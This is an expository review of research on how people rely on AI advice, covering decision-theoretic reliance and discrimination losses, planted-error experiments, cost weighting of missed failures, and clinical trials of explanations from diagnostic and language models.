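Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, base their measure on expected accuracy. They start from a contradiction in the usual terms. People who do better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself, would have scored higher by always following it, which suggests underreliance. Yet researchers often find that most errors in such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance.

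The framework treats each decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. The *reliance level* γ is how often the person sides with the AI when the two differ:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer).

Four scores then locate the person's performance:

- *R*₀, the rational baseline, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer.
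- *R*, the rational benchmark, is the score of an ideal reasoner who picks the answer more likely to be right in each case, given the available information.
- *R*ᵐ is the best score that an ideal reasoner could reach while siding with the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- *B* is the person's actual score.

With Δ = *R* − *R*₀, the two losses are

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ)/Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*)/Δ.

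Reliance loss is the drop in task performance from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the drop from siding with it on the wrong cases.

Suppose a physician and an AI disagree on 100 films, and on each film one of them is right. The AI is right on 90 percent of the 50 standard films and 30 percent of the 50 bedside films. Always following the AI gives 45 + 15 = 60 correct answers, and never following it gives 40, so the baseline is 60. An ideal reasoner follows the AI on the standard films and overrules it on the bedside films, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct answers, so Δ is 80 − 60 = 20.

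Now suppose the physician accepts 70 percent of the advice on each kind of film. She gets 33 standard films and 21 bedside films right, or 54 in all. An ideal reasoner who also had to accept the advice on 70 films would accept it on all 50 standard films and 20 bedside films, and get 45 + 6 + 21 = 72 right. Her reliance loss is (80 − 72)/20 = 0.4 and her discrimination loss is (72 − 54)/20 = 0.9. The losses total more than 1 because she scores below the baseline.

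| Advice the physician accepts | Correct answers | Best score at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on both kinds of film | 54 | 72 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 50% on both kinds | 50 | 80 | 0 | 1.5 |
| All of it | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90% on standard films, 50% on bedside films | 66 | 72 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| All on standard films, none on bedside films | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

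The ideal reliance level is 50 percent, but a physician who accepts a random half of the advice gets only 50 films right, fewer than before. Correct average trust is not enough either. A physician who knows only that the AI is right in 60 percent of these disagreements does best by accepting all of its advice, which gets 60 films right. If she accepted a random 60 percent of the advice to match the AI's accuracy, she would get 52 right. To reach 80, she has to know on which films to believe the AI.

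Discrimination loss depends partly on the reliance level, so it does not measure ability alone. A physician who accepts everything has no discrimination loss, even if she never looks at the films, because at that reliance level she has no choices left to get wrong. Physicians who accept 50 and 70 percent of the advice at random are equally unable to judge it, with a *d*′ of 0, yet their discrimination losses are 1.5 and 0.9. If an explanation raised acceptance from 70 to 100 percent on both kinds of film, the score would rise from 54 to 60 and discrimination loss would fall to zero, only because the physician deferred more. Researchers who report the two losses should therefore also report the reliance level and *d*′.

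### The two losses in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the split to the hotel reviews that Lai and Tan used. With every display, people would have scored higher by always following the AI. Always following it would also have beaten an ideal reasoner who followed the AI only as often as people did, so people clearly relied on it too little. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, which left hardly any room for complementary performance. Both losses are divided by that small gap, Δ, which makes them large and sensitive to small errors.

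People who saw heat maps and people who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy had similar reliance losses, but those who saw the statement had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues infer that the statement helped people tell when the AI was the better judge. This is puzzling, because the same statement accompanied every review and so could not show which ones the AI would judge better. People may have kept their own answer only when they felt sure of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue more generally that a summary of the AI's accuracy can be more useful than a more informative explanation if it leads people to use their own knowledge better.

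On the law-school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people did better than either fixed policy but achieved only a small part of the improvement possible under the benchmark. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed because they made people rely on the AI too much. The re-analysis confirms that people in every group sided with the AI more often than the ideal reasoner, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, meaning that people followed the AI on the wrong questions. No explanation significantly reduced this loss or the loss from over-reliance.

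By stating the AI's average accuracy, a designer could at best have removed the small reliance loss. A useful explanation would have had to show which questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

The figures are somewhat uncertain because neither experiment asked participants for their own answer before showing the advice. The re-analysis instead treats a participant's own answer as a random draw that depends on the question. The main calculation also lets the ideal reasoner memorise individual cases, which can inflate the discrimination loss. When Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases to limit this, discrimination loss was still the main source of loss on the law-school questions.

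They also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for an answer first may therefore bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to follow the advice.

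### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

People's trust in an AI can follow its reliability from case to case without improving their decisions. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants predicted other people's income category with an AI's help. When they could see the AI's confidence, they followed it more readily when its confidence was high and were more sceptical when it was low, but their accuracy did not improve.

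The likely reason is that people and the AI struggled with the same cases. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 95 percent of standard films but only 50 percent of bedside films. If a physician working alone is right on 80 percent of bedside films, learning to distrust the AI there can raise her accuracy on those films by up to 30 points. If she is right on only 50 percent, her own answers are no better than the AI's, and even perfectly calibrated trust gains her nothing. To find out whether calibrated trust could help, researchers therefore need to measure people's unaided accuracy on the cases where the AI is weak.

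In a second experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people which features had influenced each prediction. Unlike the confidence scores, these explanations did not improve trust calibration. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to expect explanations to calibrate trust better than a confidence score does.

People may also fail to act on an accurate figure for the AI's overall reliability. In the smaller visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the researchers told students that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. If it did as well on these puzzles, the students who saw its answers would have scored about 26 points higher by copying all of them.

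### Testing whether people know where the AI fails

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a simple formal version of a user's mental model:

*m*: *x* → {T, F}.

For each input *x*, the person's model of the AI represents whether they trust it to get *x* right. Researchers can test this model by showing people new cases and asking them to predict whether the AI will be right before they see its answer. If people see the answer first, they can judge it by solving the case themselves, in which case the test measures their knowledge of the task.

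A single accuracy score is misleading here too. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 films, someone who predicts success on every film is right 80 percent of the time without identifying any failures. It is better to report how many of the AI's errors people predict and how often they predict an error when the AI is right. People may also guess that the AI fails on whatever they find hard themselves. A group that has never worked with the AI can answer the same questions to show how accurate predictions based on that guess alone are.

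Without help, people often learn little about an AI's errors. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an experiment with Stall Catchers, a citizen-science project in which people judge from videos whether blood vessels are flowing or stalled. One version of the AI made more errors on stalled vessels, another made more on flowing ones, and a third was balanced. After working with the AI, 72 percent of users said they did not know, or were unsure, what types of errors it made. Only 9 of the 33 people who used one of the two unbalanced versions identified the type of vessel on which it made more errors. Most people thought the errors were evenly spread, whichever version they used.

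*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a similar weakness. People expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and they overestimated AI agents relative to themselves. Someone with this mental model may estimate an AI's average accuracy reasonably well and still not know when to overrule it.

Researchers can make the test more precise by planting a failure in the AI, so that they know exactly what there is to learn. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), people played a strategy game with AIs that stopped attacking under certain conditions. One AI failed whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this rule made better choices about when to use the AI, and could work around the failure by luring enemies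 out of that corner. But participants were not assigned to understand the rule, so those who worked it out may have been better players to begin with.

Researchers can avoid this problem by telling a random group of participants where the AI fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested much the same approach with 225 participants in three domains. Descriptions of how well the AI performed on particular kinds of cases improved joint performance, because people corrected more of its failures and relied on it more where it was more accurate than they were. Such a group would be a useful addition to a study of explanations. If direct descriptions of the AI's failures raise performance and explanations don't, then knowing about the failures would have helped, but the explanations didn't provide that knowledge.

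Predicting what the AI will do is an easier test to set up, but a high score has several possible sources. In Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, 69 people predicted the moves of an AI that played an extended version of noughts and crosses. Instead of marking predictions right or wrong, the researchers measured

prediction error = |AI's score for its own move − AI's score for the predicted move|,

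where the AI's score for a move is its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. Someone who predicts a move that the AI rated equally good has an error of zero. By this measure, two versions of the explanations led to visibly different results on six of the 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong marking revealed a difference on only one.

The newer version of the explanations listed the AI's five best options for its most recent move. On three of the six predictions, the game continued much as before, and choosing from the old list usually worked. On the other three, the game had changed, and people who had seen the list chose outdated moves from it significantly more often than people who had not. A team that tested only predictions where the game continued as before would have concluded that people who saw the list understood the AI, when they could have done as well by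 copying from it.

### Later trials without the explanation or with a changed AI

When people work on new cases without the AI, trusting it or deferring to it can't raise their score. Any improvement then has to come from knowing the task better, provided that a comparison group shows how much people improve through practice alone.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used this design with 628 online participants, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Everyone worked without AI on five cases before the main part and five after it. In the main part, one group worked without AI, another saw ordinary explanations of why the recommended exercise was suitable, and three saw contrastive explanations, which compare the recommended exercise with another choice.

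In one example, a 62-year-old woman wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and the AI recommends pilates. The ordinary explanation lists all the advantages of pilates, including that it suits her fitness and takes place indoors. The contrastive explanation says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. A separate model, trained on laypeople's choices, predicted which alternative people were likely to have in mind.

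People who saw these contrastive explanations improved their unaided decisions significantly more than people who saw ordinary ones, and they did no worse while the AI was helping. The improvement was larger when the comparison was with a likely choice than with a random one, though the difference was only marginally significant. The experiment tested people immediately afterwards, so it shows that they learned something about choosing exercises but not how long they would remember it.

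Good performance with an AI often does not carry over to work without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game scored by the number of discs a player holds. AI assistance raised their scores while they had it. In later rounds without it, they held only 0.25 discs more per game than people who had never had it (95 percent interval −0.58 to +1.09). However, the AI helped players through conversation rather than a fixed explanation.

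A further set of trials can restore the advice without the explanation. People who have learned where the AI fails should still overrule it in the right places. If their ability to tell right advice from wrong drops to the level of people who never saw explanations, they were probably using the explanation to check each case. Comparing these trials with ones that still include the explanation controls for fatigue and practice.

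Changing the AI's error pattern is a more demanding test. In the example with 100 disagreements, suppose an update makes the AI right on 30 percent of the standard films and 90 percent of the bedside films. Its average accuracy has not changed, so the right level of overall trust is the same, and someone who accepts every suggestion still scores 60. But a physician who learned the old pattern, and keeps following the AI on standard films and overruling it on bedside films, falls from 80 correct answers to 20 (15 on standard films and 5 on bedside films). A physician who checks the evidence for each suggestion can adapt at once, if the explanation still makes checking possible.

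This is an extreme case, and people who get feedback would notice that something had changed. Researchers can record how many cases they need to recover. To test overall trust instead, researchers can change the AI's average accuracy while keeping its relative strengths and weaknesses the same. If the AI gets worse, people who track its reliability should follow it less, while people who only defer to it should follow it as much as before.

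### Judging one's own ability

People can side with the AI on the wrong cases because they misjudge how likely the AI is to be right or how likely they are to be right themselves. Guo and colleagues acknowledge both causes, but their discrimination loss does not separate them. Self-assessment clearly matters. In the smaller puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each additional point of confidence people had in their own answer went with 42 percent lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation.

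Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, tested whether explanations affect these judgements. In their first study, 149 German estate agents were given four apartments. For each one, they either predicted the listing price themselves or delegated the prediction to an AI without seeing its answer. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 10 percent. Beforehand, half of the agents saw plots of how each feature, such as living space, affected the AI's predictions in general, but they saw no explanations for the four apartments.

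The explanations raised the share of delegated apartments from 41 to 54 percent and lowered the average error from €335,426 to €183,929. The researchers checked several possible reasons separately:

| Possible reason | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents priced apartments better | Share of their own predictions that were accurate | 10.8% without explanations, 14.4% with them (p = .22) |
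| Agents understood the AI better | Guesses of what the AI would predict | No clear improvement |
| Agents thought the AI more accurate | Estimates of its accuracy | 63.8% without, 68.7% with (p = .21) |
| Agents trusted the AI more | A trust questionnaire | Up 0.93 points on a seven-point scale |
| Agents judged themselves better | Confidence minus actual accuracy | Overconfidence down from 43.3 to 29.3 points (p < .01) |

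Greater trust accounted for part of the extra delegation but not for better choices of what to delegate. Von Zahn and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped mainly by making agents less overconfident, so they handed over apartments they would have priced badly.

Greater delegation can't explain all of the gain. If agents had delegated 54 percent of the apartments with the same average errors as the group without explanations, the overall error would have fallen by about €45,000, less than a third of the actual fall. The rest may not all come from better choices, because errors in euros depend heavily on a few expensive apartments and each agent priced only four apartments. Even with explanations, agents did worse than the AI alone, whose average error was €113,524.

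The study also tested whether the explanations taught agents about prices. For one of the four apartments, agents had to decide whether to delegate before they saw any details, so a better sense of their own limits could not help them choose. If they had learned about prices, they should still have priced such apartments better. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, but the reported test implies a 95 percent interval of roughly €160,000 either way, so a sizeable learning effect remains possible.

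A second study used 30 loans instead of apartments and asked 152 finance and insurance workers (after exclusions) whether each borrower had repaid. Explanations lowered overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 points, raised delegation from 53.5 to 59.1 percent and raised accuracy from 63.2 to 66.0 percent (p = .042). Participants also rated their confidence for each loan, which shows whether they knew which loans they could judge.

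| | Accuracy of earlier participants without AI | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

Confidence fell more on the harder loans, so people distinguished the two kinds somewhat better. But the gap in confidence grew only from 2.3 to 5.2 points, while the gap in accuracy was about 34 points. On the easier loans, people were already too unsure of themselves, and the explanations made this worse. An explanation that lowers confidence could therefore do harm when people are already cautious and competent.

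The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the extra delegation came through better self-assessment. The estimates were 23 percent in the first study and 104 percent in the second. Both depend on strong assumptions because neither study varied people's confidence independently of the explanation.

Confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's way of predicting differed from their own. Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that the contrast draws attention to things people would otherwise overlook, such as a feature that a loan officer had considered unimportant. Participants gave these ratings after seeing the explanations, so those who noticed a difference may have doubted their own methods more from the start. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to AIs whose logic resembles or contradicts the reasons they gave beforehand.

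## When catching the AI's failures matters more than average accuracy

Average accuracy gives every wrong decision the same weight, so an AI's rare failures hardly affect it. It is therefore a poor main score when missing a failure does far more harm than objecting unnecessarily, as when an AI overlooks a cancer. It is also a poor choice when an organisation employs a person as a safeguard, because that person's job is to find the failures. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, people can raise their average accuracy by accepting everything the AI says.

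*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last problem. Eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without AI advice, four weeks apart. The advice raised their accuracy from 83.2 to 91.7 percent. But the AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, so pathologists who copied every suggestion would have been 97.7 percent accurate. An explanation that led them to stop checking the AI's advice would therefore have seemed very successful if judged by average accuracy.

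### Putting a price on missed failures

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 20 wrong. Physicians see its advice with one of two types of explanation. They reach the right diagnosis when they catch an error and a wrong one when they reject a correct answer.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught, out of 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 980 | 0 | 15 |
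| Wrong final decisions | 18 | 23 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97.7% |

A is more accurate, but B prevents ten missed failures while adding 15 wrongful rejections. If each missed failure causes a loss of *M* and each wrongful rejection a loss of *W*, the total loss is 18*M* under A and 8*M* + 15*W* under B. B has the lower total when *M* is more than 1.5 times *W*. If *M* is ten times *W*, the total is 180*W* under A and 95*W* under B.

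More generally, let *q* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *D* the share of its errors that people catch, and *R* the share of its correct answers that they reject. Then

average cost per case = *qM*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *q*)*WR*,

and B is better than A when

*M*/*W* > (1 − *q*)(*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ) / [*q*(*D*ᴮ − *D*ᴬ)].

The break-even ratio depends heavily on how often the AI fails. If people catch and reject the same shares as in the example, the ratio is 0.28 for an AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time, so B would do better even on plain accuracy. For an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the ratio is about 31. Rarity alone is no reason to favour detection, because the rarer the failures are, the more harm each one has to do to justify extra vigilance.

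Researchers should decide how heavily to weight each kind of error before they see the results, since a convenient choice of weights can rank almost any pair of explanations either way. Where people disagree about the weights, publishing the break-even ratio lets readers apply their own. A single *M* may also be too crude, because missing pneumonia and falsely detecting it are both AI failures but have different consequences for patients.

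### Testing how people handle rare failures

If an AI is wrong on 2 percent of films and each participant reads 20, two-thirds of the participants will not see an error. Even the 5,264 readings in the pathology trial included errors on only about 15 different cases. Researchers therefore usually plant errors, showing wrong advice more often than it would occur in practice.

The best planted errors are mistakes the AI has made in the past. If researchers invent errors instead, they should check that experts agree on what is wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* simulated intensive care with safe and unsafe AI recommendations, and a pilot with other doctors found 93 percent agreement with the researchers' labels. Researchers can also plant a bad explanation next to unchanged advice to test whether people pay attention to explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating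 medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling which patient features went with which contributions to the dose. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled explanations could pass for a rare but plausible case.

Planting errors in the AI's advice changes how people behave. Someone who has just caught three mistakes will look harder for a fourth, while someone who has seen none may stop looking. One remedy is to begin with a run of correct advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right on the first ten mammograms and wrong on 12 of the other 40. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.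 The opening run probably made readers more trusting, and the 30 percent error rate afterwards should have made them warier than they would be in practice, but the totals don't show which effect was larger.

Researchers can see how much people's vigilance changed by analysing the first error each person meets separately from later ones. They can also plant errors at different rates in different groups, such as 5 and 25 percent. If both groups catch the same share of errors, the results are more likely to hold at the real error rate. Withholding feedback also helps, unless people would get it at work.

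The results then need reweighting to match the real error rate. Suppose half the advice in an experiment is wrong, and people catch the same share of wrong advice and reject the same share of correct advice as in the example above. They would be 79 percent accurate with B and 55 percent with A, but at the real error rate of 2 percent, A is half a point more accurate. Researchers can reweight by estimating *D* and *R* from the experiment and putting them into the cost formula with the real *q*. If some kinds of failure are more common in practice than in the experiment, each kind needs its own *D* and weight.

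An error of one percentage point in the estimate of *R* changes the forecast for 1,000 cases by almost ten wrongful rejections, whereas the same error in *D* changes it by only a fifth of a missed failure. The experiment therefore needs many cases where the AI's advice is correct, because one made up mostly of cases where the AI is wrong would measure *R* badly.

Reweighting also can't correct for a change in people's vigilance when errors occur at the real rate. If people with B then caught only 30 percent of errors instead of 60 percent, B would prevent four missed failures instead of ten, and the break-even ratio would rise from 1.5 to 3.75.

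How many errors each person has to see depends on the comparison. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in *D* from 40 to 55 percent, researchers need about 170 independent judgements of wrong advice in each group. Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are more careful than others. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between them, the numbers are as follows:

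| Errors each person sees | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 170 |
| 2 | 102 |
| 4 | 68 |
| 8 | 51 |
| 20 | 41 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few errors. A reasonable compromise would be to include four errors among 40 cases and give different participants different errors. Showing that a safeguard is nearly perfect takes more errors, because researchers can claim with 95 percent confidence that people miss fewer than 5 percent of failures only if participants catch about 60 independent pieces of wrong advice without a single miss.

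### Transparent models and unusual cases

Experiments with planted errors have often disappointed people who expected transparency to expose an AI's mistakes. The best-known early series is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the 3,800-participant work that Rosenfeld cites against explanations. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw how the model worked, including that it added $350,000 for every bathroom.

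The researchers used that formula to invent an apartment that the model would price far too high, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They showed it last so that the mistake would not lower people's trust earlier. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not (p = .003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. Seeing a simple formula helped people guess the model's predictions for ordinary apartments. It made no significant difference to how closely they followed those predictions, so an average over ordinary apartments would have missed the harm.

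The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which people gave their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In a fourth experiment, they showed half the participants a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The transparent model again led to worse corrections than the black box among participants who saw no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who did.

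This supports the idea of distraction, but the warning appeared only on the apartments the model got wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would also have overruled good predictions if an imperfect detector had flagged them. The invented apartment also had no true price, so the researchers could measure how far people moved away from the model's prediction but not how accurate their own estimates were.

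### Clinicians with a biased diagnostic model

Heat maps worked little better with clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Each saw two cases without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

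Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases. The model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, and the heat map highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the map had good reason to distrust the prediction.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | No heat map | Heat map |
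|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heat maps recovered 2.3 points (95 percent interval −2.7 to +7.2). The study concludes that the maps did not reduce the harm. That conclusion is a little too firm, because the interval includes a recovery of more than half the harm, but a designer could hardly rely on the maps as a safeguard.

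The table also shows that an average can hide this kind of harm. If 2 percent of cases involved the biased predictions, clinicians without heat maps would still gain 2.6 points on average. Their average would fall only if that share exceeded about 20 percent.

A follow-up study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), tested whether hiding wrong predictions works better than explaining them. In it, 259 clinicians treated similar patients, seeing three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers chose half of those six because the model was wrong about at least one condition. One group saw every prediction. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

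| Conditions the AI got wrong | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still failed to give needed treatment about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have assumed that a withheld prediction meant the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating these patients may do more harm than overtreating them, so a score that weighted errors by harm would penalize the method heavily.

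The comparison with no AI is less reliable than the one between the two AI groups, because the unassisted cases always came first. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid a few correct predictions too, to imitate an imperfect system, but a real system would also show some wrong ones.

### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

The clinicians had to reject individual predictions. A person who approves a model for use has to notice when it relies on a feature it should ignore, often without knowing what to look for. Researchers call such a feature a spurious cue. For example, a model might diagnose arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray because that hospital sent most of the arthritis cases in the training data.

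In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such cues by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category. They checked that the resulting model relied on the cue. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives median ratings, which should be low for the flawed model.

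| Explanation | Sound model, unwarned | Flawed model, unwarned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who were not warned did not reject the flawed model, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only people who saw the importance of named concepts rejected it. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user supplies, so people can use it to confirm that a model relies on hospital tags only if they already suspect the tags.

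The median ratings support explanations somewhat more than the paper's conclusion does. Unwarned people rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one when they saw heat maps or concepts, but rated both equally high when they saw no explanation. A one-point difference may be enough to prompt a closer look, though it doesn't amount to rejecting the flawed model.

In tests without participants, heat maps also raised false alarms, often marking the hospital tag even when the model did not use it. An auditor who trusted them might have rejected sound models. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task.

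### Clinical trials with language models

These studies tested older models, and the explanations were mostly pictures or formulas. Language models produce explanations in fluent prose, and recent trials have examined whether physicians catch the models' errors.

Training in AI use does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given error-free advice. If the whole loss came from the three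 altered cases, it averaged about 23 points per case. Physicians did not have to consult the AI, but about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its list of five possible diagnoses, or its step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation (95 percent interval 0.3 to 14.2).

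Spitzer and colleagues' own figures give little support for their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists repeated it 30 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31 percent of the time with the diagnosis alone. The list of five looked harmful, since radiologists who saw it repeated the model's wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent of cases.

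The groups also received different advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right on 80 percent of the cases instead of 75. The results still favoured the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when the researchers kept only cases on which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this also removes cases in which AI support could have made the most difference.

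Physicians sometimes do much better than the AI advice they receive. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that recommends fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, following the AI's recommendations was associated with better outcomes overall than the treatment clinicians had given. This advantage disappeared in certain complex cases, where clinicians might most want help.

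The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw a single treatment recommended by the AI chose a treatment that experts rated optimal 56.3 percent of the time. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice 31.8 percent of the time. Physicians without AI chose optimally 47.1 percent of the time, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

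Physicians chose the AI's exact treatment more often than they would have done alone, and the increase was no larger when the advice was good, so they were not simply spotting bad advice and ignoring it. But when the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, such as one with slightly more fluid, and these choices were optimal much more often than more distant ones. A researcher who recorded only whether physicians accepted the recommendation would have missed this. The study tested forms of advice, not explanations, but it shows that planted errors do not always worsen experts' decisions.

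The pathology trial also needs careful counting, because the rate of agreement with the AI's wrong answers overstates overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its answer 77.5 percent of the time, in 93 readings. In 81 of those, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The advice turned a correct diagnosis into the AI's wrong one in only 12.

### Flawed reasoning, confident wording and AI critiques

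An AI can also give faulty reasons for a correct answer, or leave out an important step. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice. Each of its 800 online participants saw one picture with a described situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. They then said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted one type of flaw in some of the reasoning and left the rest intact.

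| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Each person judged only one item, so earlier errors could not have put them on guard. But asking them to look for errors could have made them more alert, so readers who are not asked would probably find fewer. Omissions were the hardest flaws to find and also the most common in reasoning that six AI models wrote for similar situations. People who missed a flaw trusted the AI about as much as people who had read reasoning without flaws.

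The 15.5 percent false-alarm rate looks much worse when the results are reweighted to make contradictions rare. If 20 of 1,000 explanations contained a contradiction, readers would report about 14 of them along with 152 clean ones, so more than nine in ten reports would be false alarms. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because some clean reasoning in the experiment led to a verdict that disagreed with the reference answer, and readers may have been objecting to the verdict.

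Confident wording, with phrases such as "without doubt", lowered the share of readers who reported an error to 40.5 percent, from 47.0 percent with neutral wording and 50.4 percent with cautious wording. Park and colleagues interpret this as less scrutiny. But these averages appear to include the clean reasoning, since readers reported 58 percent of the flaws on average across the three types, which is higher than any of these averages. Confident wording may therefore have made people less ready to report an error whether or not there was one, which is a change in *c* more than in *d*′. Confident wording did not change how much people said they trusted the AI.

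If readers overlook omissions, another AI could look for them. Park and colleagues also asked AI models to check the reasoning. When asked a general question, the models found 31 percent of omissions. When given a list of error types to look for, they found 79 percent. In both cases, they wrongly flagged 20 percent of the clean reasoning. An instruction aimed at omissions raised detection to 90 percent, but it also raised false alarms to 50 percent.

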